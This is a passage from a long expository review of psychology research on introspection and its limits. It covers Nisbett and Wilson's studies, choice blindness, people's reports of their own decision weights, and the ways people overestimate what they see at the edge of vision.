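People can be wrong about their reasons because they introspect inaccurately or because they do not introspect at all. To separate these possibilities, Nisbett and Wilson described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess what would influence the answers. If participants have inside information about their choices, they should identify the influences more accurately than these observers.

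In the word-pair study, the observers' guesses resembled the students' own reports, and both were slightly worse than chance at predicting the real effects. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found something similar in experiments on emergencies. People were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present, but they insisted that the others had not affected them. Observers who heard about the experiments agreed that other witnesses would make no difference.

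The most detailed comparison came from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

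The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real influences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers knew just as well (0.98), presumably because everyone expects good grades to make a person seem clever. On the other ratings, the readers were wrong in much the same way as the observers.

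Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote a criticism of this comparison by the psychologist Peter White, who argued that the accuracy of a report does not show how much introspection went into it. Two people may give the same answer about whether it is raining, although one looked out of the window and the other checked the forecast. This is a good objection to the result for intelligence, where both groups were right, but it is weaker where both were wrong. Readers who could see the real influences would have had no reason to repeat the mistakes of people who had never opened the file, so the shared mistakes suggest a common source. The figures are also rough, because each correlation rests on only five influences, and Nisbett and Wilson report no comparison with observers for the stockings.

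They also drew a general test from the study. Even a correct report shows that people are aware of what influenced them only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows just the general situation.

### A theory that passes for a memory

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people fluently explain their choices, they are judging which causes would be plausible rather than observing the actual ones. Suppose someone says that she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. She may have thought of an obvious reason why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody she strongly disliked had been there. That check uses private information, but she has not observed the guests causing her enjoyment, even though her answer feels like a memory of what happened.

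On this account, people identify the real cause when it is easy to notice and makes sense. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. The account also predicts that people will go wrong when the real cause seems silly, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and that they will credit sensible causes that had no effect.

People sometimes say that something influenced them when it had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched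 a film. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had.

In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people credited a plausible but false cause for their idea instead of the real one. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within a minute, most had tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

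These studies cannot show how often people misjudge their reasons in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports, which suggests that psychologists' theories of behaviour are wrong in the same cases as everyone else's.

#### Content and process

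Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that they know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. But they doubted that people have access to the processes that produce these things. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right about that step, but he had no idea how his uncle's surname had come to him.

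White complained that nobody had drawn this distinction clearly. One difficulty is that when a shopper thinks "I'll take the cheapest", the thought is both something in her mind and part of how she chooses.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, defends introspection in a different way. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process, which is the proper object of introspection, and have confused introspecting with reasoning and remembering. On this view, someone who is wrong about what caused their choice has not introspected badly, because introspection cannot reveal causes. This fits the narrow meaning of "introspection", but it is little help to people who want to know why they did something.

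### The brain's interpreter

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a case in which the person explaining a choice could not have known its real cause. He studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two halves, to control severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. After the operation, a picture shown to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right half, which can make the left hand point but usually cannot produce speech.

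Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen the hand choose the shovel but had not seen the snow. It produced a reason that fitted what it had seen, apparently without any sense of guessing. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter.

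This is confabulation in the strict sense, a sincere explanation produced without access to the facts. It proves that a brain can confabulate smoothly, but it doesn't establish whether healthy brains do so routinely, because the left half of a healthy brain would have received the information about the snow and might have reported it.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that everyone interprets themselves in much this way. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people work out their own beliefs, decisions and intentions with the same mental system they use to work out other people's. This system receives sensory information, mental images, bodily feelings and inner speech, but it never receives a decision or a judgement directly. People know themselves better than strangers do mostly because they have more evidence, including their own inner speech.

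Carruthers does not claim that these interpretations are usually wrong. A friend who has watched a shopper for years may well know why she bought the stockings, and the shopper has watched herself for longer. His account is therefore hard to refute by comparing people with observers, because a person could explain her choices more accurately than any observer and still be interpreting, using evidence that the observers lack.

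#### When did I decide?

In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009), William Banks and Eve Isham tested whether people also infer when they made a decision. They asked people to press a button whenever they liked and then use a fast-moving clock to report when they had decided to press. A beep followed each press after 5 to 60 milliseconds, which made the press seem to come slightly later than it had. The longer the delay, the later people said they had decided, even though they had made the decision before the beep sounded. At every delay except the shortest, they reported deciding after their muscles had begun to move.

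In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. Delaying the video by 120 milliseconds moved the reported time of their decision 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham conclude that people work out when they decided from when they seem to have acted.

If people had relied only on the video, however, the reported time should have moved by the full 120 milliseconds. It moved by about a third of that, so something else also affected their reports, perhaps an impression of the decision itself or just the feeling of the finger pressing the button. The experiments show that later events alter the reported time of a decision. They do not rule out some direct awareness of deciding, and no participant was wrong about having decided to press.

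### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study showed that some shoppers had wrongly explained their choices, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to identify individuals who make this kind of error.

An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and a volunteer pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the volunteer picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter hid a second card showing the other face behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to give the volunteer the face they had rejected.

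Each of the 120 volunteers saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter switched three of them. Volunteers immediately reported only 46 of 354 switches, or 13%, and no more than 26% even counting everything they said in interviews afterwards. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more switches than people with two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Johansson and Hall's group named the effect choice blindness.

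Most volunteers explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a switch, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched and unswitched choices.

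In the follow-up study, 80 new volunteers noticed 27.5% of the switches. This time Johansson and colleagues analysed the wording by computer and encouraged some volunteers to talk for up to a minute. They again found very few differences. One volunteer with the wrong card said that the woman looked kind and reminded them of a good friend.

Even if false explanations look just like ordinary ones, that doesn't mean the ordinary ones are also inventions. Johansson and Hall's group raised the possibility that they are in 2005, as a "radical reading" of their results. But people may simply describe what is attractive about the photograph they are holding, and when there has been no switch, the description may well match what attracted them in the first place.

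#### Are there any motives to observe?

In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* (2026), the psychologist Nick Chater accepts the radical reading and takes it further. He argues that people fail to see their motives because they have no stable beliefs and desires to see. He thinks the mind makes up reasons as fast as anyone asks for them. If people could really introspect, he argues, they would respond very differently to a switched card than to an unswitched one, because their explanation would no longer make sense.

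Chater's claim is much stronger than Nisbett and Wilson's or Carruthers's. On Carruthers's view, a woman who says she left her job because she was bored is interpreting herself, and she may be right, since there is a fact about whether she was bored. Chater thinks she had no settled motive to discover and that her answer helps to create one.

Choice blindness does not support such a strong conclusion. To explain a choice, people have to remember what they chose. A volunteer who forgets which of two faces she pointed to will give reasons for the wrong one, whether or not she had a real preference when she pointed. A preference between two unfamiliar faces, formed in a few seconds, is also unrepresentative of human motives. The same volunteer might be much harder to fool about which candidate she had voted for.

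#### Guided recall

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the volunteers could remember their choices but had not tried to. They repeated the card trick with 30 students. For one of the three switched choices, the experimenter left the card face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them look at it.

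The interviewer first took the student back to the moment of choosing, asking them to hear the question again and picture the two faces as they had first seen them. The interviewer then asked about each step, such as which part of the right-hand face the student had looked at first, but never asked why the student had made the choice. The interviewer supplied no details about the faces and repeatedly brought the student back from general explanations to that particular moment.

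After these interviews, students detected 80% of the switches (20 of 25), compared with 33% (16 of 48) without them. Both figures include switches that students identified only afterwards. Immediate detection rose from 10% to 32%, so most students still did not object as soon as they turned over the wrong card, even after half an hour of guided remembering.

The interviewer knew which cards were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, and argue that having one person interview and another perform the trick would have changed the trick. But a transcript would not show a tone of voice or a pause. Repeating the study with an interviewer who did not know which cards were wrong would settle whether such cues influenced the results.

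Even if the result holds, it mainly concerns memory. Students who spend half an hour picturing a face will recognise it better, but this does not prove that they have correctly described how they chose it. The students described their choices in detail. Some said they had compared the faces feature by feature, while others said they had imagined meeting each woman and noticed how they felt. Response times suggest that these accounts were not just invented, since students who described an immediate choice had taken 1.2 seconds on average, against 4.5 seconds for those who described a struggle. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to record eye movements and see whether a student who says she started with the left-hand picture really did.

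#### Noticing without saying

People may also notice a switch and not mention it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the first experiment had ruled this out. In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues reported evidence in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often do this, at least in experiments run on a computer.

The experimenters showed each volunteer 30 pairs of pictures and switched eight of the choices. The first experiment used colour photographs and had 41 volunteers, and the second used black-and-white faces and had 23. After each choice in the key trials, the chosen or the rejected picture appeared for five seconds while a camera measured the volunteer's pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The volunteer then explained the choice. At the end, the experimenters revealed that they had switched some pictures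 and asked the volunteers to identify the affected pairs.

People immediately objected to 56% of the switches in the first experiment and 60% in the second, far more than with the cards. Of the photographs they had said nothing about, they later identified 83% as switched, but only 29% with faces. Their pupils widened more after switches than after ordinary trials, whether or not they objected at the time.

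Many of the people who had kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Nine of the ten who never objected in the first experiment thought the wrong pictures were part of the study, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for choosing them. One volunteer exclaimed on seeing the wrong picture and then calmly explained why they had chosen it. This volunteer was playing along and held no false belief about the choice, so the explanation was a misleading report rather than an introspective error.

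The pupil measurements alone do not prove that people noticed the switches. An earlier team also found wider pupils after unreported switches, but attributed this to extra mental effort without awareness. The result is also weakest for the most important trials, those in which people failed to identify the switch even afterwards. In these trials, pupils did not widen reliably in the first experiment, which had only 16 to analyse, although they did in the second. People's ability to pick out the switched pairs at the end is better evidence, but they had learned about the trick by then, and some may have worked out which picture they must have chosen. More convincingly, 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment mentioned the switches before the experimenters had told them anything.

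Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over fully to the card trick. A computer fault is easier to imagine than a photograph changing as it crosses a table, and repeated switches make people suspicious. On the first switch, only 10 of the 41 objected at once. The original 13% therefore almost certainly overstates people's choice blindness, but nobody yet knows by how much. Faces were also much harder to remember than photographs of different scenes, so choice blindness may partly reflect difficulty remembering unfamiliar faces.

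### When people get their reasons right

Choice blindness experiments ask people about a single choice, and the experimenter has no record of their real reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead had people make so many choices that the pattern revealed their reasons. The final analysis included 1,144 people from across the United States in five studies.

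In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options. Two of these studies used homes to rent, and the third used films. As an incentive, people in the film study would have to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

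The simplest model of such a choice gives each attribute a weight w and each option a score x on that attribute:

Value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose Ana is choosing a home and gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and everything else a weight of zero. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.62 to her. One that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.50, so she chooses the bigger home. Ben, who considers only kitchens, chooses the other. One choice provides little information about a person's weights, but after 100 choices a computer can estimate the weights that best explain them.

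Many people take shortcuts, as Ben does. They may use only one attribute, count several attributes equally, or note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Earlier studies assumed that everyone fully weighed every attribute. Only 40% of the people in these studies did, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of the shortcuts.

Morris and colleagues then compared the weights that each person reported with the weights that best fitted that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without people who had done this. The results also barely changed when the researchers left out the attributes that people said they had not used, so people were not merely remembering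 which attributes they had ignored.

People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's questionnaire answers about how much insight they had did not predict it.

#### Better than an observer

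High accuracy alone would not have persuaded Nisbett and Wilson. They had already suggested that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists who could partly report how they weighed evidence were only reciting what they had been taught. They wanted such reports compared with people's beliefs about how someone else would weigh the same evidence.

The remaining two studies made a demanding version of that comparison. Each of 421 observers saw all of one original participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and short cuts. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned more money for better answers. They did fairly well for homes, with an average correlation of about 0.63, and poorly for films, with about 0.32. The original participants' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they also knew better which short cuts they had used.

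By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, these people were aware of what had influenced them. They cannot have relied only on common theories about homes and films, or on looking back over their choices, because the observers could do both. They might have had personal theories, such as "I'm someone who hates small rooms". Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, though the two findings they cite don't rule it out. Observers of a similar age and background did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves.

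The results would have surprised most experts. In a separate survey, 147 decision scientists read a description of the home studies and predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior academics gave the lowest predictions, at 0.32. The experts were right about the short cuts, predicting that 36% of people would report them all correctly.

Carruthers can accept these findings, because people who silently say "too small" 40 times have evidence about themselves that observers lack. The findings are harder for Chater to explain, because if people had invented their motives only when asked, their answers should not have matched the pattern in their 100 earlier choices better than a paid observer's did. Something that guided those choices lasted long enough for people to report it, but it may have lasted only as long as the experiment. Ana may have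 decided on the first screen that size mattered most, and might decide differently when she looks for a real home.

### Which causes people can report

The findings from 1977 and 2025 conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters asked about different kinds of cause. Morris and colleagues showed people the possible reasons in a table, told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had them make the same kind of choice 100 times. The shoppers chose once, without warning, and Nisbett and Wilson were interested in an influence that no shopper would treat as a reason for preferring a stocking. Nisbett and Wilson had written that alerting people in advance might improve their reports.

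People can often report what they considered while making a choice. They know roughly which features they cared about and how much, and when they follow a simple rule they can usually say what it was. They are less good at describing how they combined several considerations. However, this evidence comes from artificial choices, such as choosing between homes described in a table of nine attributes. People may have more trouble saying what swayed them after visiting real homes.

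People are much worse at judging influences they never weighed as reasons, such as the position of an item, a word learned a few minutes earlier, the presence of other witnesses or the noise of a saw. They overlook real influences of this kind and report ones that had no effect. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would join the two lines of research. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give to an attribute, but nobody has yet tested in this task whether people can report the change.

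Shoppers can be expected to find it hard to tell whether position caused their choice. If it did, they would have chosen differently had the goods been in another order, but each shopper sees only one order. Even if she could remember every thought she had at the table, she could not learn from those thoughts what she would have done if the goods had been arranged differently. The experimenters know that position affected choices only because they compared many shoppers.

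The person who took the red mug from the right-hand end of the shelf may therefore be right that they liked the red. They may have noticed the colour, enjoyed it and reached for the mug, while its position determined which mug they were looking at when they stopped browsing. In that case "I like red" is a true but incomplete explanation. They make a mistake if, when asked about the mug's position, they say it had no effect on their choice.

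## Wrong estimates of how much one sees

The person looking at the red mug would probably say that they see the whole kitchen at once, in colour and fairly sharply, including the curtains at the edge of their vision. Many people believe this about their own sight, and experimenters can test the belief by changing what is at the edge of a person's vision.

The anatomy of the eye gives some reason to doubt that people see as much detail as they think they do. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) explain in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that cones, the retinal cells that respond to colour and fine detail, become more than ten times sparser within a few tens of degrees of the point a person is looking at. Eye movements only partly make up for this. People making a peanut butter sandwich look at the bread, the jar, the knife and their hands but never look straight at most of the room,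 yet the room does not look blurred to them.

Suppose someone secretly swaps the green kitchen curtains for grey ones, and the person at the table doesn't notice. If the person at the table thinks the curtains are still green, they are wrong about the curtains. If they think they would have noticed a swap, they are wrong about how much information they get from the edge of their vision. They may also think their visual experience contains a clear expanse of green at the edge. If it contains nothing so definite, they are wrong about the experience itself, and only this is an introspective error in the strict sense. People often confuse these mistakes, but someone can be wrong about the curtains and right about how the curtains look to them, if the brain has supplied the missing green.

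### Why the whole scene seems to be in view

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë explained why people would believe that they see everything even if they did not. Someone in a kitchen who wonders whether they see the curtains clearly has to turn their eyes or attention to them, which makes the curtains clear. The same happens with every other object they check, so everything seems to have been clear all along, much as a refrigerator light seems to be always on to someone who keeps opening the door. On this account, the kitchen serves as an external memory, and the brain does not need to store the details because the person can quickly look again.

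Daniel Dennett offered a similar diagnosis. According to Beatson and colleagues, he thought that people confuse information they could easily get with information they already have in mind. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* adds that changes normally come with a flicker or movement that draws attention, so people are used to noticing whatever happens around them, even in places they were not attending to.

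This account convincingly explains where the belief comes from, but it does not prove that the belief is false. Every check would also succeed if visual experience were sharp throughout.

Supporters of the account also draw different conclusions from it. Dennett thought that people do not have the rich experience they believe they have. *Beyond the Grand Illusion* argues that the visual world is no illusion, even if the brain holds no detailed copy of it. Ordinary people believe, correctly, that the kitchen is full of detail and that they can see it. The idea of a detailed picture in the head comes from a theory of vision, which they need not believe. This is a good defence of someone who says only "it's all there, and I can look at any of it". It is a weaker defence of someone who says that the curtains look sharp while looking at the mug, or who is sure that they would notice if the curtains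 changed.

### Changes that people expect to notice

People miss large changes when a blink, a blank screen or a cut in a film hides the moment of change, which psychologists call change blindness. *The hazards of perception* describes a study by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin in which an experimenter stopped a pedestrian and began a conversation. Workmen then carried a door between the two, and another person took the experimenter's place behind it. Only half the pedestrians noticed the switch. People also miss very slow changes. In one experiment in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, 58 people watched videos in which a colour gradually changed, and they noticed only 4 of 174 changes.

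Change blindness alone is weak evidence of how much people see at any one moment. *Demystifying visual awareness* discusses a film in which two women talk at a table, and between shots one woman's scarf disappears and the plates change. To notice that the scarf is gone, a viewer has to see it, remember it and compare the memory with the new scene. The paper suggests that viewers who expect no trick may take in a great deal about the scene in general and still not notice that the scarf has disappeared.

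People's predictions about what they will notice are more revealing. In 2000, Levin and colleagues asked people how well they would spot such changes. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that these people predicted 83% accuracy for changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed. In later work by Levin's group, some people said that the changes would "just pop out", and fewer than 15% mentioned memory when explaining their predictions.

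People in that later work were still too optimistic when they imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two shots. Nobody's visual experience of a scene lasts an hour after the scene has gone, so these people must have been overrating their memory, or their habit of storing what they see. This mistake about their abilities does not show that they would have misdescribed what they were seeing.

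Beck and colleagues then tested whether people understand how much noticing a change depends on looking for one. Students saw a photograph of 4 to 11 objects for two seconds, then a blank screen for a fifth of a second, then the same photograph with one object replaced. Those who knew that something would change did better than those who were searching for a pair of glasses and were unexpectedly asked about the change. The difference was largest when there were many objects. Other students, asked to predict their results, expected to do equally well in both situations.

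The experimenters had told the predictors which object would change. Someone who knows that the clock will turn into a picture must imagine not knowing this, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to vision. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* reports another objection, by Daniel Smilek and colleagues, that people have had no practice in judging whether they would notice such an unusual change. They often make better predictions about familiar situations, such as driving.

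The experiment in *Observers overestimate how much they see across the visual field* (Cohen, Feibes and Shanahan, 2025) avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on remembering an earlier scene. People first studied pictures of Taylor Swift and Margot Robbie. They then moved an arm out to the side to show how far from the centre of their gaze they thought they could still tell the two apart, and pointed to 53° on average. In a test inside a dome that filled their view, they could tell them apart only out to 17°. They also overestimated how far out they could judge objects, colours and scenes.

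These people were plainly wrong about what information they had at the edge of vision, though their experience there may still have been as vivid as they thought.

### Colour at the edge of vision

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, removed colour from the edges of people's view as they looked around a scene. Their 160 volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets that showed real scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street performance, and tracked where they were looking. Their only task was to explore. The first four scenes were ordinary. The fifth stayed in full colour for seven seconds, then over the next five seconds lost its colour everywhere except in a circle around the point where the volunteer was looking. The circle moved with the volunteer's eyes for the remaining eight seconds.

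The experimenters then asked four questions. The first was whether the volunteer had noticed anything strange, and the last was whether anything had been different about the colours. Finally, they put the volunteer back into the scene, switched the colour at the edge on and off, and asked whether the volunteer had noticed this before. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no to every question.

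| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

Nearly a third of these people failed to notice that the scene was grey outside a circle with a radius of 10°, which covers less than 5% of the visual field. The other 70% did notice, and that share rose steadily as more of the scene lost its colour, so colour at the edge of vision clearly makes some difference to most people.

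The eye's limits cannot explain why volunteers missed the loss of colour. The edge of the retina has about 4,000 cones per square millimetre, and people see colour there nearly as well as at the centre if the patches are large enough. Every volunteer could see the grey once the experimenters pointed it out, and they were astonished to have missed it. Attention matters a great deal. When 20 of the volunteers came back and deliberately looked for the loss of colour, they noticed it about half the time with a circle of 37.5°, which is still less than a third of the visual field.

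Cohen and colleagues concede that their method cannot prove that people were unaware of the grey at the time. People may have experienced it and forgotten it, or experienced it in a way that never reached memory. Cohen and colleagues consider forgetting unlikely, because it would be odd to see the colour vanish from 95% of the world and forget it at once. That is reasonable, but the colour took five seconds to fade, so a person's experience might have become gradually greyer without their noticing any change.

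A volunteer who took off the headset believing that the whole street had been in colour was wrong about the street, but may not have been wrong about their experience. Cohen and colleagues offer two possibilities. The brain may fill in colours it has already seen or expects, in which case the edge did look colourful to the volunteer, as they believed. Or the volunteer may have experienced no colour there, in which case they were wrong about their experience too.

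Later work by the same laboratory counts against one version of filling-in, in which memory supplies the edges of a scene. Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* describes an experiment in which people familiar with a picture were better at noticing that its edges had turned grey or scrambled. If memory supplied the edges, people should find missing colour harder to notice in scenes they know well. Cohen proposes that familiarity expands the area a person is aware of, and that people judge the richness of their sight by the places they know best.

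In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) also found that 33% of people noticed the loss of colour after a glimpse of a familiar neighbouring view, compared with 0% in the comparison group. Each group had six people, so the difference appears to be two people against none, which could easily be chance.

### A lower standard of evidence

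Another hypothesis is that people see the edge of the scene poorly but overestimate what they see there. *Defending subjective inflation* (Knotts, Michel and Odegaard, 2020) uses the term "subjective inflation" for the finding that people are more willing to report seeing something, or more confident about it, at the edge of vision or outside their attention, even when they are no more accurate there than at the centre.

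In a typical experiment, people try to detect a faint stimulus that may appear at the centre or the edge of vision. The experimenters raise the contrast at the edge until sensitivity is equal in both places. People still report a stimulus more often at the edge, whether or not one is there. In terms of the pain example, their criterion is more like Ruth's at the edge and more like Omar's at the centre. Telling them after every trial whether they were right does not remove the difference.

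Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, doubts that this tells us anything about experience. People might apply the lower criterion only when they make a judgement after perceiving the scene, in which case it wouldn't change how the edge looks. Knotts and colleagues reply that the effect survives correction, as real illusions do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Abid had already argued that prejudices and superstitions survive correction too, but Knotts and colleagues find it hard to believe that anything like them affects the detection of faint stripes.

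Their argument in that exchange is the stronger one, but they admit that no experiment can yet settle the question directly. As with Ruth and Omar, we cannot tell from yes-or-no answers whether the evidence or the criterion has shifted. They suggest that inflated vision may feel less like seeing extra colours and more like sensing that a horse continues behind a post that hides its middle.

If they are right, inflation is an odd argument for the view that people see little. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that, on this hypothesis, someone who reports a pattern that isn't there would have an illusory experience of one. The content at the edge of their experience would be wrong, but there would be no less of it. Their report of what they experienced would be correct.

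Inflation also does not seem to be general. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* reports the opposite result. People judged the tilt of one striped patch at the centre and another 30° away, then chose the judgement they thought more likely to be right. The experimenters had adjusted the contrast so that both judgements were equally accurate, yet people trusted the central one more. They were attending to both places, so inflation may still occur where people are not attending, which is most of the visual field most of the time. In another experiment that Beatson and colleagues describe, people had to tell beaches from deserts, mountains and forests, a task well suited to the edge of vision, and they trusted the edge more than the centre. People seem to have some idea of which tasks suit the edge of their vision.

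Beatson and colleagues conclude that overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, and that the visual system also alters how the edge of vision looks. Their best evidence is the uniformity illusion. If someone stares at the middle of a display whose edges have a different colour or pattern, after a few seconds the edges often seem to match the middle. In a 2026 study, Marte Otten's group waited until people reported this and then changed the middle to match the real edges. Although the whole display was now uniform, many people kept seeing the false colour or size at the edges for several seconds. A careless report, or a failure to attend to the edges, would not produce this after-effect. Still, people rarely stare at one spot for so long in ordinary life, so the illusion shows that the brain can fill in the edge, but not how often it does.

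### Partly seeing what one denies seeing

In the studies described so far, people claim to see more than they do, but they may also claim to see less than they do. In the most famous demonstration of inattentional blindness, people count the passes in a basketball game, and about half fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walks through it. Many psychologists conclude that these people were not aware of the gorilla at all, and that awareness therefore requires attention. That conclusion relies on people's answers when an experimenter asks whether they noticed anything unusual.

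Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested those answers on about 25,000 people online. In the first experiment, 374 people judged which arm of a cross was longer after seeing it for a fifth of a second. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told the participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

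In further experiments, people who denied noticing a line also did better than chance at naming its colour. In the last two experiments, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the walls of a display while an extra object crossed it for five seconds. Those who missed the object could name its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not the side it had been on. The effect was very small in the fifth and largest experiment, where the sensitivities that Nartker and colleagues report correspond to about 52% correct for colour and 55% for shape.

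#### Cautious answers

The experimenters also asked some people the usual question when nothing extra had appeared. Earlier studies of inattentional blindness had not done this, and without it nobody can work out the criterion. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those who saw a display with an extra shape said that they had noticed something, and so did 7.3% of those who saw a display without one (after a small standard correction). With the formula given earlier:

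z(0.71) ≈ 0.55 and z(0.073) ≈ −1.45

c = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

The criterion was therefore cautious, but sensitivity was high, at about 2. With that sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84% of people would have reported the shape, and 16% would have reported one that wasn't there. By this estimate, nearly half of those who missed the shape did so because they wanted more evidence before saying yes.

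They may have had good reasons for hesitating to say yes. Some may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that a yes would suggest they had neglected the counting. Their caution may also have been sensible, because for someone with this sensitivity, a criterion of 0.45 gives the fewest wrong answers if the chance that anything extra appeared is about 29%. People who had no reason to expect an extra shape might well have put the chance even lower.

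The calculation does not distinguish cautious answers from introspective errors. Someone who suspects that they saw a shape but says no to be safe has given a misleading report, but has no false belief about their experience. They would be making an introspective error if they saw the shape dimly and concluded that they saw nothing.

#### What the reviewers disputed

The journal *eLife* printed two reviewers' comments with the paper, and one reviewer thought the results supported a much smaller claim. In the first experiment, 107 people denied noticing the line, of whom 68 then located it correctly and 39 did not. If those 39 were guessing, about 39 others must have guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who had some information. Counting these 29 as having noticed lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same correction changes the rate by less than three percentage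 points in the fifth experiment. On these figures, a fair number of people still missed the line or the shape completely.

Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it assumes that each person either saw the line or didn't. They think awareness comes in degrees and that inattention weakens it without removing it. The data fit both views. Each person had only one surprise trial, because they would expect a second, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from a single "super subject". A score of 63.6% could mean that 29 people saw the line well and 78 saw nothing, or that all 107 had a faint impression of it. The pooled score cannot show that any particular person saw more than they reported.

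The strongest evidence for faint impressions comes from the third experiment, in which people also rated their confidence. The less sure people were that they had noticed nothing, the better they located the line. Even the 204 who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did slightly better than chance. The reviewer objected that 18 of these people also said they were highly confident about the line's position, which suggests they had misread the questions. Fourteen of the 18 were right, and the reviewer thought the effect would probably disappear without those 14. But it would be unfair to discard only the correct answers. If all 18 are excluded, roughly 58% of the remaining answers are correct, which is borderline evidence that people did better than chance.

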